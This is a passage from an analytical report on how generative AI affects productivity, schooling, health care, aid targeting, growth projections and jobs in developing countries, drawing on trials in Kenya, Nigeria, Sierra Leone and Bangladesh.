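These percentages can't be compared directly. A developer who needs 56 per cent less time can finish 2.3 times as many tasks in an hour (1 ÷ 0.44), a gain in output of about 127 per cent. Someone who spends three hours a day on email saves about 22 minutes by cutting that time by 12 per cent, and there is no evidence that the employer earns more as a result.

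The most basic reason to doubt that such gains would carry over to a poor country is that few people there do this work. Most work in very small businesses in farming, retail and hospitality. A programmer in Nairobi might gain as much as one in Seattle, but help with coding is no use to a farm labourer at work.

In the office trials, researchers also chose the task for the worker. Someone who has to write a press release can usually tell whether the AI's draft is any good, and can use most of it. The Kenyan owners had to decide which problem to work on, pick from about two dozen suggestions and then spend their own money on the ones they chose. Otis and colleagues argue that this difference explains why their result was the reverse of that in the earlier experiments they reviewed, where the least skilled workers gained the most. If they are right, AI could narrow gaps between workers in a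 Kenyan call centre but widen them between nearby shops.

Saving time is also worth less to people who have time to spare. A trader who waits all afternoon for customers gains little from writing her adverts in half the time, unless the adverts bring more customers. By contrast, an office worker's employer can fill the time saved with other paid work.

### Competitors, scale and time

The Kenyan trial is strong evidence that the mentor caused the effects measured on its participants. Owners were randomly assigned to get the mentor, few dropped out, and Otis and colleagues found no sign that owners in one group affected those in the other. That check does not cover rivals outside the trial. The 640 owners were spread across Kenya, so a cybercafe that attracted new customers with gaming accessories probably took some of them from a cafe that nobody surveyed. Part of the 15 per cent gain may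 therefore be other businesses' loss, as with the shops in Akinyi's town.

Gains of this kind may also shrink as more people use the tool. The mentor most often suggested community engagement (59 times) and market research (51 times), and it proposed a loyalty programme 41 times. One food stall with a loyalty card may win customers from the others at the same bus stop, but if every stall has one, they all give away free meals and none gains an advantage. Similarly, if a forecast leads millions of farmers to plant the same profitable crop, the price will fall at harvest, although people who buy food would benefit.

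Even very large experiments have this problem. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) tested seven uses of generative AI on an online shopping platform, in experiments with 30,000 to 13 million participants each. The researchers roughly calculate that these participants were still a small fraction of the relevant users, so the experiments measure what happens when a small share of shoppers see AI-written product descriptions and the rest do not.

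The Kenyan surveys ended about two months after the owners got the mentor. An owner who learned to ask better questions might have gained more by the following year, and one who had cut prices might have raised them again. Models have also improved a lot since 2023, and a newer one might prompt a trader for her costs before suggesting a discount. Only another trial can show whether that would turn the weaker owners' loss into a gain.

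## Trials in schools, clinics and aid programmes

Pupils, patients and families receiving aid usually depend on a teacher, clinician or official to use AI well on their behalf. Trials in these settings therefore test the staff and institution as well as the software, and a good result in a few closely supervised schools may not carry over to a whole country.

### AI tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

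In June and July 2024, nine state secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, ran an after-school English programme with an AI tutor for pupils aged about 15 (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). Pupils worked in pairs at computers with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher opened each session with a prepared prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of handing over answers, then walked round to keep the pairs on task. About half of the eligible pupils signed up. A lottery gave places to 657 of them, and the other 671 got no extra teaching.

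*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a trial in Sierra Leone in late 2025. Fab AI works on technology for the children who are learning least. Teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly responds with questions, in two of their four weekly maths lessons.

| | Nigeria | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | English | Maths |
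| Length | 12 sessions of 90 minutes over six weeks | 90 minutes a week for eight weeks |
| What the comparison group got | No extra teaching | Ordinary maths lessons |
| Effect in that subject (standard deviations) | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Pupils missing from the final test | 36% with a place, 50% without | 8% of those tested at the start |

Both effects are large for education, where the median trial in low- and middle-income countries raises test scores by 0.10 standard deviations. The figure often given for Nigeria, 0.31, also covers questions on digital skills and AI, which pupils were bound to answer better after six weeks with Copilot. The schools' own end-of-year English exam is a fairer test because the programme did not design it, and the effect there was 0.21.

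The Nigerian pupils with places also got 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room. De Simone and colleagues argue that the extra hours cannot explain much of the gain, since human tutoring has little effect in groups of that size, but the trial had no group that got the same hours without AI. The Sierra Leonean pupils had no extra lessons, so extra time cannot explain their gain.

The more serious problem in Nigeria is the missing pupils. Researchers can test how much they matter by discarding the top scorers among the tutored pupils until both groups have the same share present, which here means the best 22 per cent. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect stays positive and significant. That is surprising, because if marks follow a bell curve, dropping the best 22 per cent lowers a group's average by almost 0.4 standard deviations, more than the whole effect. The overall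 effect also falls from 0.31 to 0.16 without the largest school. San Martin and Sajid (2025), reviewing the paper for the World Bank, reran the code and reproduced every result, so a calculation error is unlikely. The tutoring probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The Sierra Leonean trial lost few pupils, and a separate company marked the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. But the trial compared only 24 classrooms with 24 others, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

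### What a tutoring gain is worth

Nigeria's programme cost about $48 per pupil, and adding one more pupil would have cost about $9. De Simone and colleagues calculate that it produced benefits worth 161 to 260 times its cost. They use Kenyan data to convert the English gain into 14 per cent higher wages, and assume that the advantage lasts through a 40-year working life. But they tested the pupils at the end of the six weeks and not later. If the gain faded within a year, nearly all of the benefit would disappear.

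Neither trial shows whether the gains lasted. De Simone and colleagues predict that a full school year of perfect attendance would produce a gain of about 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that each extra day adds as much as the last. That would lift an average pupil above almost 99 per cent of her peers, and a six-week trial cannot support such a prediction.

Claims that pupils gained "years" of learning need similar care. The World Bank counts one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries, so an ordinary year adds at most about 0.2 standard deviations. On that scale, the Nigerian gain in English of 0.24 standard deviations is 1.1 years, while the original paper puts it at 1.5. Google and Fab AI give 1.2 to 1.7 years for Sierra Leone. These figures are so high for a few weeks' work largely because pupils in many poor countries learn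 so little in a normal year.

### Who gained most

Pupils who were already doing well gained most in both countries. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by about 0.195 for each standard deviation of maths ability that a pupil started with:

- A pupil one standard deviation above average: 0.258 + 0.195 = 0.45
- An average pupil: 0.26
- A pupil one standard deviation below average: 0.258 − 0.195 = 0.06

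In Nigeria, pupils from better-off homes also gained more. Many of the poorer pupils had rarely or never used a computer before. Girls gained more than boys, though one girls-only school with low earlier marks seems to account for much of that. In both countries the tutor widened the gap between pupils in the same school, but no group appears to have lost, unlike the weaker traders in the Kenyan business trial. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the widening gap is a challenge and plans trials in other countries (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). Researchers have already registered one in India (Valdes Aspillaga, 2026, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*).

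The pupils in these trials were also not the poorest. The Nigerian team chose schools with computer labs, and both trials reached only children still in secondary school.

### Chatbots without guidance

In a trial in Türkiye, high-school pupils practised maths with one of two versions of GPT-4. One worked like the standard ChatGPT, and the other gave hints that teachers had written. Both groups did better during practice than pupils without a chatbot. When the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used the ordinary version did worse than those who had never had one, by 0.09 standard deviations in the World Bank's comparison of tutoring studies. The hints removed most of the harm. Many pupils with the ordinary version had used it as a shortcut and so got less practice.

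AI can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. They scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without AI. The gains lasted among students who asked ChatGPT to explain things and faded among those who had it write the essay. Students chose how to use it, so this difference may partly reflect differences between the students themselves. Only 9 per cent of users relied on it just to do the work, and American undergraduates may find it easier to resist doing so than 15-year-olds with homework.

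Children in poor countries who use AI to study mostly do so alone, with a free chatbot and no teacher checking their prompts. This is closer to how the Turkish pupils used the ordinary chatbot than to the tutoring in Benin City, so the large share of chatbot use in poorer countries that goes to coursework cannot be counted as learning.

The World Bank puts the average effect of AI tutoring at 0.12 standard deviations, about half of what the two African trials found. That average combines 17 estimates from six studies. Only three of the estimates come from Africa, while ten come from two American studies, one of which tested a programme that alternates human tutors with software. The average is therefore a weak guide to what a Nigerian school should expect, though probably a more realistic one than the result of the best pilot.

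### A right answer, a better decision, a healthier patient

Medical researchers can test whether a model answers correctly, whether clinicians make better decisions with it, or whether patients end up healthier. Results are most impressive on the first measure, less so on the second, and least on the third.

| Outcome | How researchers check it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | Practice cases or exam questions | Models matched general doctors by 2024 |
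| A better decision | Doctors review records of real visits | Fewer errors and better treatment plans in Kenya |
| A healthier patient | Staff follow up patients after the visit | No significant difference in Kenya |

OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. But practice cases come with the relevant symptoms already written down, while in a real clinic the patient may not mention them or the clinician may not record them. The World Bank reports that in a study in Nigeria, a model that could see only the health worker's notes did not reliably spot missed diagnoses. The health workers found its feedback helpful but could not tell the good advice from the bad.

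The best evidence on clinicians' decisions and patients' health comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks what a clinician types into the patient's electronic record and warns of possible mistakes. Penda and OpenAI first studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

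In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to receive the tool. Between April and July 2025 the two groups of officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients. A panel of experts decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 per cent).

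The raw figures are slightly worse for AI, but they are not a fair comparison. The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, so the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

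A small benefit would have been very hard to detect. Without AI, only about 20 in every 1,000 patients had a treatment failure, and the trial's best estimate was that the tool cut this to roughly 15. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of that size, researchers would need about 22,000 patients if they randomised each patient separately, and more if they randomised clinicians instead. The trial analysed 9,347. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

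In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer called Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her to refer a baby who turned out to have a heart defect. The trial was too small to show how often such rare successes happen.

### Better records or better care?

The trial's evidence on clinicians' decisions is mixed. Reviewers of 2,000 records gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found little difference in how clinicians handled particular conditions. Among feverish patients, 46 per cent got the right antibiotic treatment without AI and 42 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Malaria prescriptions and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not differ either. Part of the improvement may therefore be in record-keeping, since a tool that comments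 on the record encourages clinicians to fill it in better. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from one of the institutions involved, mentions the lack of effect on patients in its text but not in its headline.

Clinicians also often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. The experts considered the clinicians' choices justified in only 28 per cent of cases. Training clinicians to respond to the alerts might do more for patients than a more accurate model.

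The tool cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower in the AI group. But a clinic needs computers, electricity and electronic records to use it. Penda already audits its clinicians regularly, which probably left less to improve. A rural public clinic might gain more from such a tool, if it could run it.

### Tuberculosis screening

AI that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is much more established. The disease is curable but kills over a million people a year, and low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended such software as an alternative to human readers. The software can also find people who have no cough or fever yet and would otherwise go on infecting others.

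The software's accuracy has two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom it clears. Suppose a health team X-rays 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, and uses software with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent.

- Sick people flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Healthy people flagged by mistake: 9,900 × 0.20 = 1,980

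The team now has to run laboratory tests on 2,070 people to find 90 cases of tuberculosis. Where the disease is rare, the follow-up tests can cost more than reading the X-rays.

Two assessments in the World Bank's report show that whether the software saves money depends on what it replaces. In clinics in Maharashtra, India, which already took X-rays, it was more accurate and cheaper than radiologists. At travelling lung-health camps in Nigeria, where the alternative was asking people about their symptoms, adding portable X-ray machines and software found only eight more cases and raised the cost significantly.

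A trial in Malawi found that computer-aided screening helped people start treatment. Starting treatment is closer to better health than a correct reading is, but it does not show that patients were cured. In Rwanda, a tool that graded eye scans for diabetic damage raised the share of patients who followed up on a referral by 30 per cent compared with slower human grading, perhaps because patients learned their results sooner.

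### How few studies measure patients' health

The World Bank reports that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The figure comes from a review by Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert, who screened over 280,000 papers in March 2026 with help from GPT-5 and found 9,762 about AI health tools. They then kept only studies of tools that supported front-line workers and were tested on real patients and providers in settings with few resources. Of the 57 that remained, 17 measured such effects, which is 0.17 per cent of the 9,762.

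The headline figure of 0.2 per cent is easy to misread because the 9,762 articles include work on hospital specialists and rich countries, which the 17 exclude. A good trial of AI in a Swedish hospital, for example, would count only towards the total. The share of all the articles that measure patients' health must therefore be higher than 0.2 per cent. Among the 57 relevant studies, it was 30 per cent (17 ÷ 57). The count itself is more useful, since 17 studies are very few for a health minister who has to choose between tools for malaria, pregnancy, eye disease and other conditions. Some of the 17 measured only the cost or amount of care, so even fewer may show healthier patients.

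### Finding poor households through phone records

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash quickly to poor people without visiting them, but it had no register of who they were. Researchers working with the government used a model to predict each mobile subscriber's poverty from satellite images and phone metadata, which are records of how people use their phones rather than what they say. The Novissi programme then sent money by phone to those predicted to be poorest. This method missed fewer poor people than choosing recipients by district would have.

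That success raised hopes that phone records could permanently replace household surveys. The government of Bangladesh and GiveDirectly tried this in a cash programme for the poorest 21 per cent of households. Interviewers visited 5,000 households and measured their consumption. A model then looked for patterns linked to low consumption in more than 1,500 features of their phone use, and used them to predict the consumption of all 106,000 households that might qualify. The researchers compared these predictions with a proxy means test, which predicts consumption from possessions and requires a visit to every household.

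| Method | Share of poor households found | Poor households reached, if 210 in every 1,000 get cash |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 21% | 44 |
| Phone records | 32% | 67 |
| Proxy means test | 52% | 109 |

The phone method improved on a lottery by only about a third as much as the conventional method did, and it sent 68 per cent of the money to households that did not qualify. Phone use was a weak indicator of who was poor. Some poor households had no SIM card or changed numbers often, and the researchers could not link 6 per cent of households to any phone records. Only 45 per cent of households thought the phone method was fair.

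The phone method is cheaper because nobody has to visit every home, but the savings would have to be very large to make up for its errors. If a programme has $1 million and phone records are free, the phone method can give out the full amount, and $320,000 reaches poor households. If surveys cost $200,000, the proxy means test can give out only $800,000, but $416,000 of that reaches poor households. The phone method would deliver more to poor households only if surveys took more than 38 per cent of the budget (1 − 32 ÷ 52).

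The different results in Togo and Bangladesh are compatible because the phone method was compared with choosing whole districts in Togo's emergency and with a proper survey in Bangladesh. For a sudden flood or epidemic, the phone method may still be the best option available, but in a permanent programme its mistakes would leave the same families out year after year.

### From pilots to national programmes

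The World Bank sees strong support for using AI tutoring at scale, but cautions that the studies are few and may overstate the average effect. The pilots had staff that national programmes seldom have. In Sierra Leone, the researchers stationed a monitor in every school to charge the tablets, fix technical problems and track whether lessons took place. There were 12 monitors for the 871 pupils in the Gemini classrooms, or about one for every 73. Nigeria's programme also had trained monitors, but still lost some sessions to power cuts and internet failures.

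Supervision matters because it affects how many pupils use the tool. In Sierra Leone, 69 per cent reached the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. Google and Fab AI had expected far fewer, since voluntary use of new educational tools often stays at around 5 per cent. The average effect on all pupils is roughly

average effect = share who use the tool enough × effect on those pupils

The researchers estimated the effect of a full 12 hours at 0.38 standard deviations, so:

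- At 69 per cent: 0.69 × 0.38 = 0.26, the trial's result
- At 20 per cent: 0.08
- At 5 per cent: 0.02

The software would be equally good in all three cases. Teachers who plan Gemini lessons into the timetable would probably keep use well above 5 per cent, but use would be unlikely to stay at 69 per cent without monitors.

In Nigeria, fixed costs such as writing the lesson guides were 43 per cent of the total, and a larger programme would spread them over more pupils. At De Simone and colleagues' estimate of $124 per pupil for a full year, a programme for a million pupils would cost $124 million, and schools without computer labs would need those first. The price of the AI may also rise. Copilot was free in Nigeria, but the World Bank warns that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers, and that free pilots can tie a government to one supplier.

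Tools that a few specialists run from a central office are easier to expand than those that need thousands of teachers or nurses to change their habits. In Sierra Leone, a machine-learning tool for managing medical supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 per cent without patients needing to know about it. But a central system can make the same mistake everywhere. Between 2015 and 2019, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people, some of whom lost jobs or went bankrupt. It took a parliamentary inquiry to establish what had gone wrong. A family wrongly refused aid in a poorer country would often have fewer ways to appeal.

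To find out what happens when the researchers leave, a government could withdraw the monitors from a random half of the schools after the first term and test pupils in all the schools a year later. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the gain depended on the monitors, and the results would also show whether any of it had lasted.

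## Estimates of productivity, jobs and income for whole economies

A trial measures AI's effect on the shopkeepers, pupils or patients who took part. To estimate its effect on a whole country, economists have to include millions of people nobody has studied, and they usually do this by multiplying a few figures together.

### From tasks to a national total

The multiplication comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one part of an economy becomes a little more productive, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly that improvement times the part's share of the economy. When transport makes up 5 per cent of an economy and becomes 10 per cent cheaper to provide, the whole economy gains about 0.5 per cent. For AI, the usual version is:

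productivity gain = share of the economy in tasks that AI could help with × share of those tasks for which people use it × average cost saving

For two invented countries, this gives:

- Richer country: 30% × 40% × 25% = 3%
- Poorer country: 10% × 10% × 25% = 0.25%

AI cuts the cost of a task by a quarter in both countries, but the richer one gains 12 times as much because it has three times as much work that AI can help with and uses AI for four times as large a share of that work. These are one-off gains. Spread over ten years, they would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in the richer country and 0.025 in the poorer one.

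The formula assumes that people spend the time they save on work worth just as much, which is often untrue of people with time to spare. It also counts only savings on work that someone already does. A district without a radiologist spends nothing on reading X-rays, so software that reads them there adds nothing to the total, even if it saves lives. The standard calculation therefore largely leaves out the gains from AI supplying missing expertise, as the World Bank hopes it will.

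### Exposure and use

The formula's first term is exposure, the share of jobs or tasks that AI could do or assist, whether or not anyone uses it for them. One common test is whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. For international comparisons, researchers often use exposure scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. The ILO's researchers sampled 2,861 tasks from a list of nearly 30,000 in Polish occupations and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate the sampled tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on the results scored the remaining tasks.

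*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines these scores with employment statistics for 141 countries and defines a country's exposure as the average score of its workers' occupations. Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry, has the highest exposure, at 0.37, and Burundi has the lowest, at 0.14. Subsistence farmers have low scores, but there are so many of them in Burundi that they account for nearly 70 per cent of its exposure. The method gives an occupation the same score everywhere, so it treats a Burundian farmer's work as the same as a Polish farmer's.

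Luxembourg is 2.6 times as exposed to AI as Burundi. The World Bank finds that exposure is about 3 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, while *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) puts the ratio at about 2. Such ratios depend partly on how researchers turn workers' scores into a national figure. In a hypothetical rich country, 80 per cent of workers are in offices and score 0.5, and 20 per cent are farmers and score 0.1. In a hypothetical poor country, the proportions are reversed. Average exposure is 0.42 in the rich country and 0.18 in the poor one, a ratio of 2.3. If exposure is instead measured as the share of workers who score above 0.3, it is 80 per cent in the rich country and 20 per cent in the poor one, a ratio of 4.

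The gap in use is much larger on any of these definitions. In April 2025, an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. The World Bank's web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives a ratio of nearly 50 for May 2025, based on visits rather than visitors. ChatGPT was used by 5.8 per cent of internet users in upper-middle-income countries and 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries, compared with 25 per cent in high-income countries.

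Murugan and colleagues found that countries' exposure scores were strongly linked to how much they use AI, in usage data from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Countries with higher exposure use AI more, and small differences in exposure go with large differences in use. In the fitted relationship, each extra 0.10 of exposure goes with 12 times as much use of Claude per person. The difference between Burundi and Luxembourg is 0.23, which on the same curve corresponds to about 300 times as much use.

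Once Murugan and colleagues accounted for national income and the share of workers in white-collar jobs, exposure scores explained almost nothing more about AI use. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* concludes that exposure scores work as a guide to where AI use will appear, but its analysis left out low-income countries for lack of data.

Headcounts also understate how much of a poor country's economy AI could affect. In India, 14 per cent of workers have office or knowledge jobs, but white-collar workers earn about 30 per cent of all wages. Hulten's theorem weights tasks by their value, so the wage share is closer to the right weight than the headcount.

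Exposure also covers both jobs that AI could take over and jobs in which it could help the worker. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports World Bank estimates that AI could automate 14.2 per cent of jobs in rich countries and 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income ones. AI could make workers more productive in 18.7 and 16.2 per cent of jobs respectively, so the potential to help is nearly equal. (The World Development Report's own figures for automation are higher, at over a third and under a tenth, presumably because it draws the line elsewhere.)

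Internet access limits how much of this potential poorer countries can use. An ILO and World Bank study of 135 countries, described by eTrade for all, found that workers in jobs vulnerable to automation are often online already, even in low-income countries. Workers whom AI could help often lack a reliable connection, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs*. Poorer countries could therefore lose jobs to AI before they see much productivity gain.

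### Projections for rich and developing economies

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who pioneered the use of Hulten's theorem for AI, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by only 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. Later studies used similar formulas with more optimistic inputs. The World Bank reports an extension of the method to 52 countries, in which expected gains are more than twice as large in advanced economies as in emerging and developing ones. Under Acemoglu's approach, about two-thirds of the difference between high-income and other countries comes from the latter's lower adoption of AI and one-third from their lower exposure to it.

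The projections then add these gains to potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain when it uses its workers and equipment fully. In the most cautious scenario, AI raises the growth of advanced economies only from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent a year. The most optimistic one looks very different:

| | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Potential growth a year without AI | 1.2% | 4.1% |
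| Potential growth a year with the largest AI gains | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Increase in percentage points | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Extra output after ten years at the higher rate | 26% | 8% |

Developing economies would still grow faster, so the gap in total output would keep closing, but more slowly. At growth rates of 4.1 and 1.2 per cent, the ratio between the two groups' output halves in about 25 years. At 4.9 and 3.6 per cent, it takes about 56. Poorer countries would therefore gain from AI but be further behind richer ones than they would have been otherwise.

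The figures are averages for the 2020s, and more than half the decade had passed when the report came out, so the optimistic scenario is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. The projections also assume that adoption stays at its present level and is the same in every industry, but the World Bank warns that adoption is highest in information technology and professional services, which are small in most poor countries.

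A twofold gap in gains also looks too small for the poorest countries. If exposure is 3 times as high in high-income countries and use is 36 times as high, the formula gives a 108-fold gap, before counting people who are offline. The group of emerging and developing economies includes large middle-income countries such as China, India and Brazil, so its average is a poor guide to Malawi.

Chaar and colleagues, who wrote their study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked specifically at low-income and lower-middle-income countries. They did not produce a growth forecast. Instead they took each term of the formula in turn and asked how poorer countries differ:

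- **Exposure:** Having fewer knowledge-intensive services makes the gain about 40 per cent smaller in low-income countries and 25 per cent smaller in lower-middle-income ones, compared with high-income countries.
- **Adoption:** A younger workforce would raise adoption by 5 to 10 per cent. Poor schooling, electricity and internet access, and the cost of AI, pull much harder the other way. About 59 per cent of people in low-income countries have no schooling, a group that hardly appears among chatbot users.
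- **Saving per task:** The evidence does not clearly point to larger or smaller savings in poorer countries.

If a rich country gained 3 per cent, lower exposure alone would reduce a low-income country's gain to 1.8 per cent, and lower adoption would reduce it much further. Chaar and colleagues cite an IMF estimate that low-income countries might gain about half as much as advanced ones, which assumes that adoption follows the IMF's preparedness scores. They point out that ChatGPT use in low-income countries is already about a tenth of that in high-income ones, a far wider gap than the scores imply. Other OECD work projects that AI will add 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over the next ten years in countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to adopt it.

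Managers expect larger productivity gains from AI than economists do. In the World Bank's survey of firms in six developing countries, managers expected AI to raise their productivity within three years by 2 per cent if it developed slowly and by 21 per cent if it developed quickly. American managers expected 3 and 8 per cent. Managers in the developing countries may have been judging a tool they had barely used, and the survey left out the smallest firms.

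### The value of time saved so far

Another approach starts from what people already do with AI. In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Anthropic's published samples of Claude conversations, sorted by task and country. They multiplied the number of conversations on each task by the hours AI saves and by the local wage for that kind of work. To include other chatbots, they assumed that people have 800 million AI conversations a week, a quarter of them with Claude.

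They illustrate the method with a single task, changing existing software, at American wages:

- 4.276% of 800 million conversations = 34.2 million conversations a week
- 34.2 million × 3.24 hours saved = 110.8 million hours
- 110.8 million hours × $50.89 an hour = $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year

For all tasks in 86 countries, the total in February 2026 was $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of those countries' combined GDP. The distribution was extremely uneven:

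| Country group | Value of time saved, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% |
| Middle-income | about 0.6% |
| Low-income | 0.1% |

High-income countries received 96 per cent of the total in dollars, partly because their wages are higher. An hour saved where people earn $20 an hour counts for 20 times as much as one saved where they earn $1. Dividing by GDP removes most of this effect, but the result is still about 42 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones.

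The size of these figures is very uncertain. The total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about the number of conversations and Claude's share of them. Claude also estimated how long each task takes with and without AI. Time saved is not the same as output, and Fan and Nguyen say their figure does not measure AI's effect on GDP.

The comparison between countries scales up from Claude use, which assumes that people use other chatbots in the same places and for the same tasks. Claude is popular with programmers and less common in poor countries than ChatGPT or DeepSeek, so the method probably understates how much time people in poorer countries save.

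Fan and Nguyen also asked which workers within each country save the time. Their index is 0 if the savings are spread across occupations in proportion to employment, and approaches 1 if they all go to the best-paid occupations. It was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where fewer than 5 per cent of workers are professionals. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months, so AI use seems to be spreading down the pay scale in more places.

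The Tanzanian figure is probably too high. The method treats help with coursework as a task of education workers, whom it counts as professionals, so a pupil who asks Claude to explain an essay question is recorded as a professional saving 2.5 hours. Coursework is the largest use of Claude in the poorest countries. To protect privacy, Anthropic also withholds tasks that only a few people in a country asked about. This removes more of the unusual tasks in countries where total use is small, so AI use in poor countries looks narrower than it is.

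### Job adverts since ChatGPT

Projections and time savings do not show whether anyone has lost a job, so economists have turned to online job adverts, which are available for many countries within weeks. Liu, Wang and Yu used 285 million American adverts to compare occupations in which AI could easily replace workers with similarly exposed occupations in which workers are harder to replace, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If adverts for the first group fell by 30 per cent and those for the second by 15 per cent, they would attribute the 15-point difference to AI. The comparison removes the effect of a general slowdown in hiring, but not the effect of anything else that reduced adverts for the first group more than the second at the same time.

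The World Bank reports a study of online job adverts in 84 economies, half of them high-income, between 2021 and 2025. Adverts for jobs that AI could replace fell markedly in the high-income countries. In the others the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance. That fits with lower AI adoption in poorer countries, but it doesn't prove that workers there are safe. Online adverts mostly cover formal jobs in cities, and many people in poor countries find work through relatives or at the factory gate. Adverts also measure only hiring, so they don't show how many existing staff keep or lose their jobs.

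An average across many countries can hide large losses in a few occupations. In South Asia, monthly job adverts fell by about 20 per cent for the white-collar jobs that AI could most easily replace, but by 1.6 per cent across all jobs. Local branches of multinational companies cut back more than purely local firms, perhaps because they can move work between countries more easily. A study of Chinese job adverts from 2018 to 2024 also found losses, mainly in entry-level and well-paid jobs in the larger, richer cities.

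Few people hold such jobs, but the jobs matter a lot to a developing economy. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2 per cent of jobs and 19 per cent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also built up exports of services, and the World Bank considers these countries especially vulnerable because many of their educated young people are already unemployed.

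### Call centres

Call centres are the clearest test so far of AI's effect on jobs in poorer countries, because chatbots can do much of the work and rich countries have moved many of these jobs to poorer ones. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that major American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home, while employment in the Philippine call-centre sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in August that overseas call-centre employment was still rising fast.

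Both trends can continue together, even if AI takes over some of the work, as long as companies close call centres in rich countries and move the remaining calls somewhere cheaper. The size of the Philippine industry is uncertain. The World Bank estimates that business process outsourcing employs about 1.3 million people there, well below the 2 million that Outsource Accelerator gives for call centres.

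Most of the years from 2016 to 2025 also came before ChatGPT. Nearly doubling to 2 million workers means adding roughly 110,000 a year on average, but that average does not show whether hiring slowed after 2022. An industry can keep growing and still provide fewer jobs than it would have without AI.

Some economists argue that AI will increase demand for call-centre work by making it cheaper. This could happen, but demand would have to grow a lot to keep every agent employed. If an AI assistant let agents handle 15 per cent more work, as in the customer-support study, a call centre would need 13 per cent fewer agents (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15) for the same number of calls. Calls would have to rise by 15 per cent to prevent that loss. If chatbots also answered half the calls without an agent, calls would have to more than double.

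### Who receives the income

Higher productivity in a country does not guarantee that its people receive the extra income. Some of the money goes to the companies that sell AI, some to their suppliers and some to customers through lower prices. National statistics track these flows unevenly:

| Who might gain | What countries record | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|
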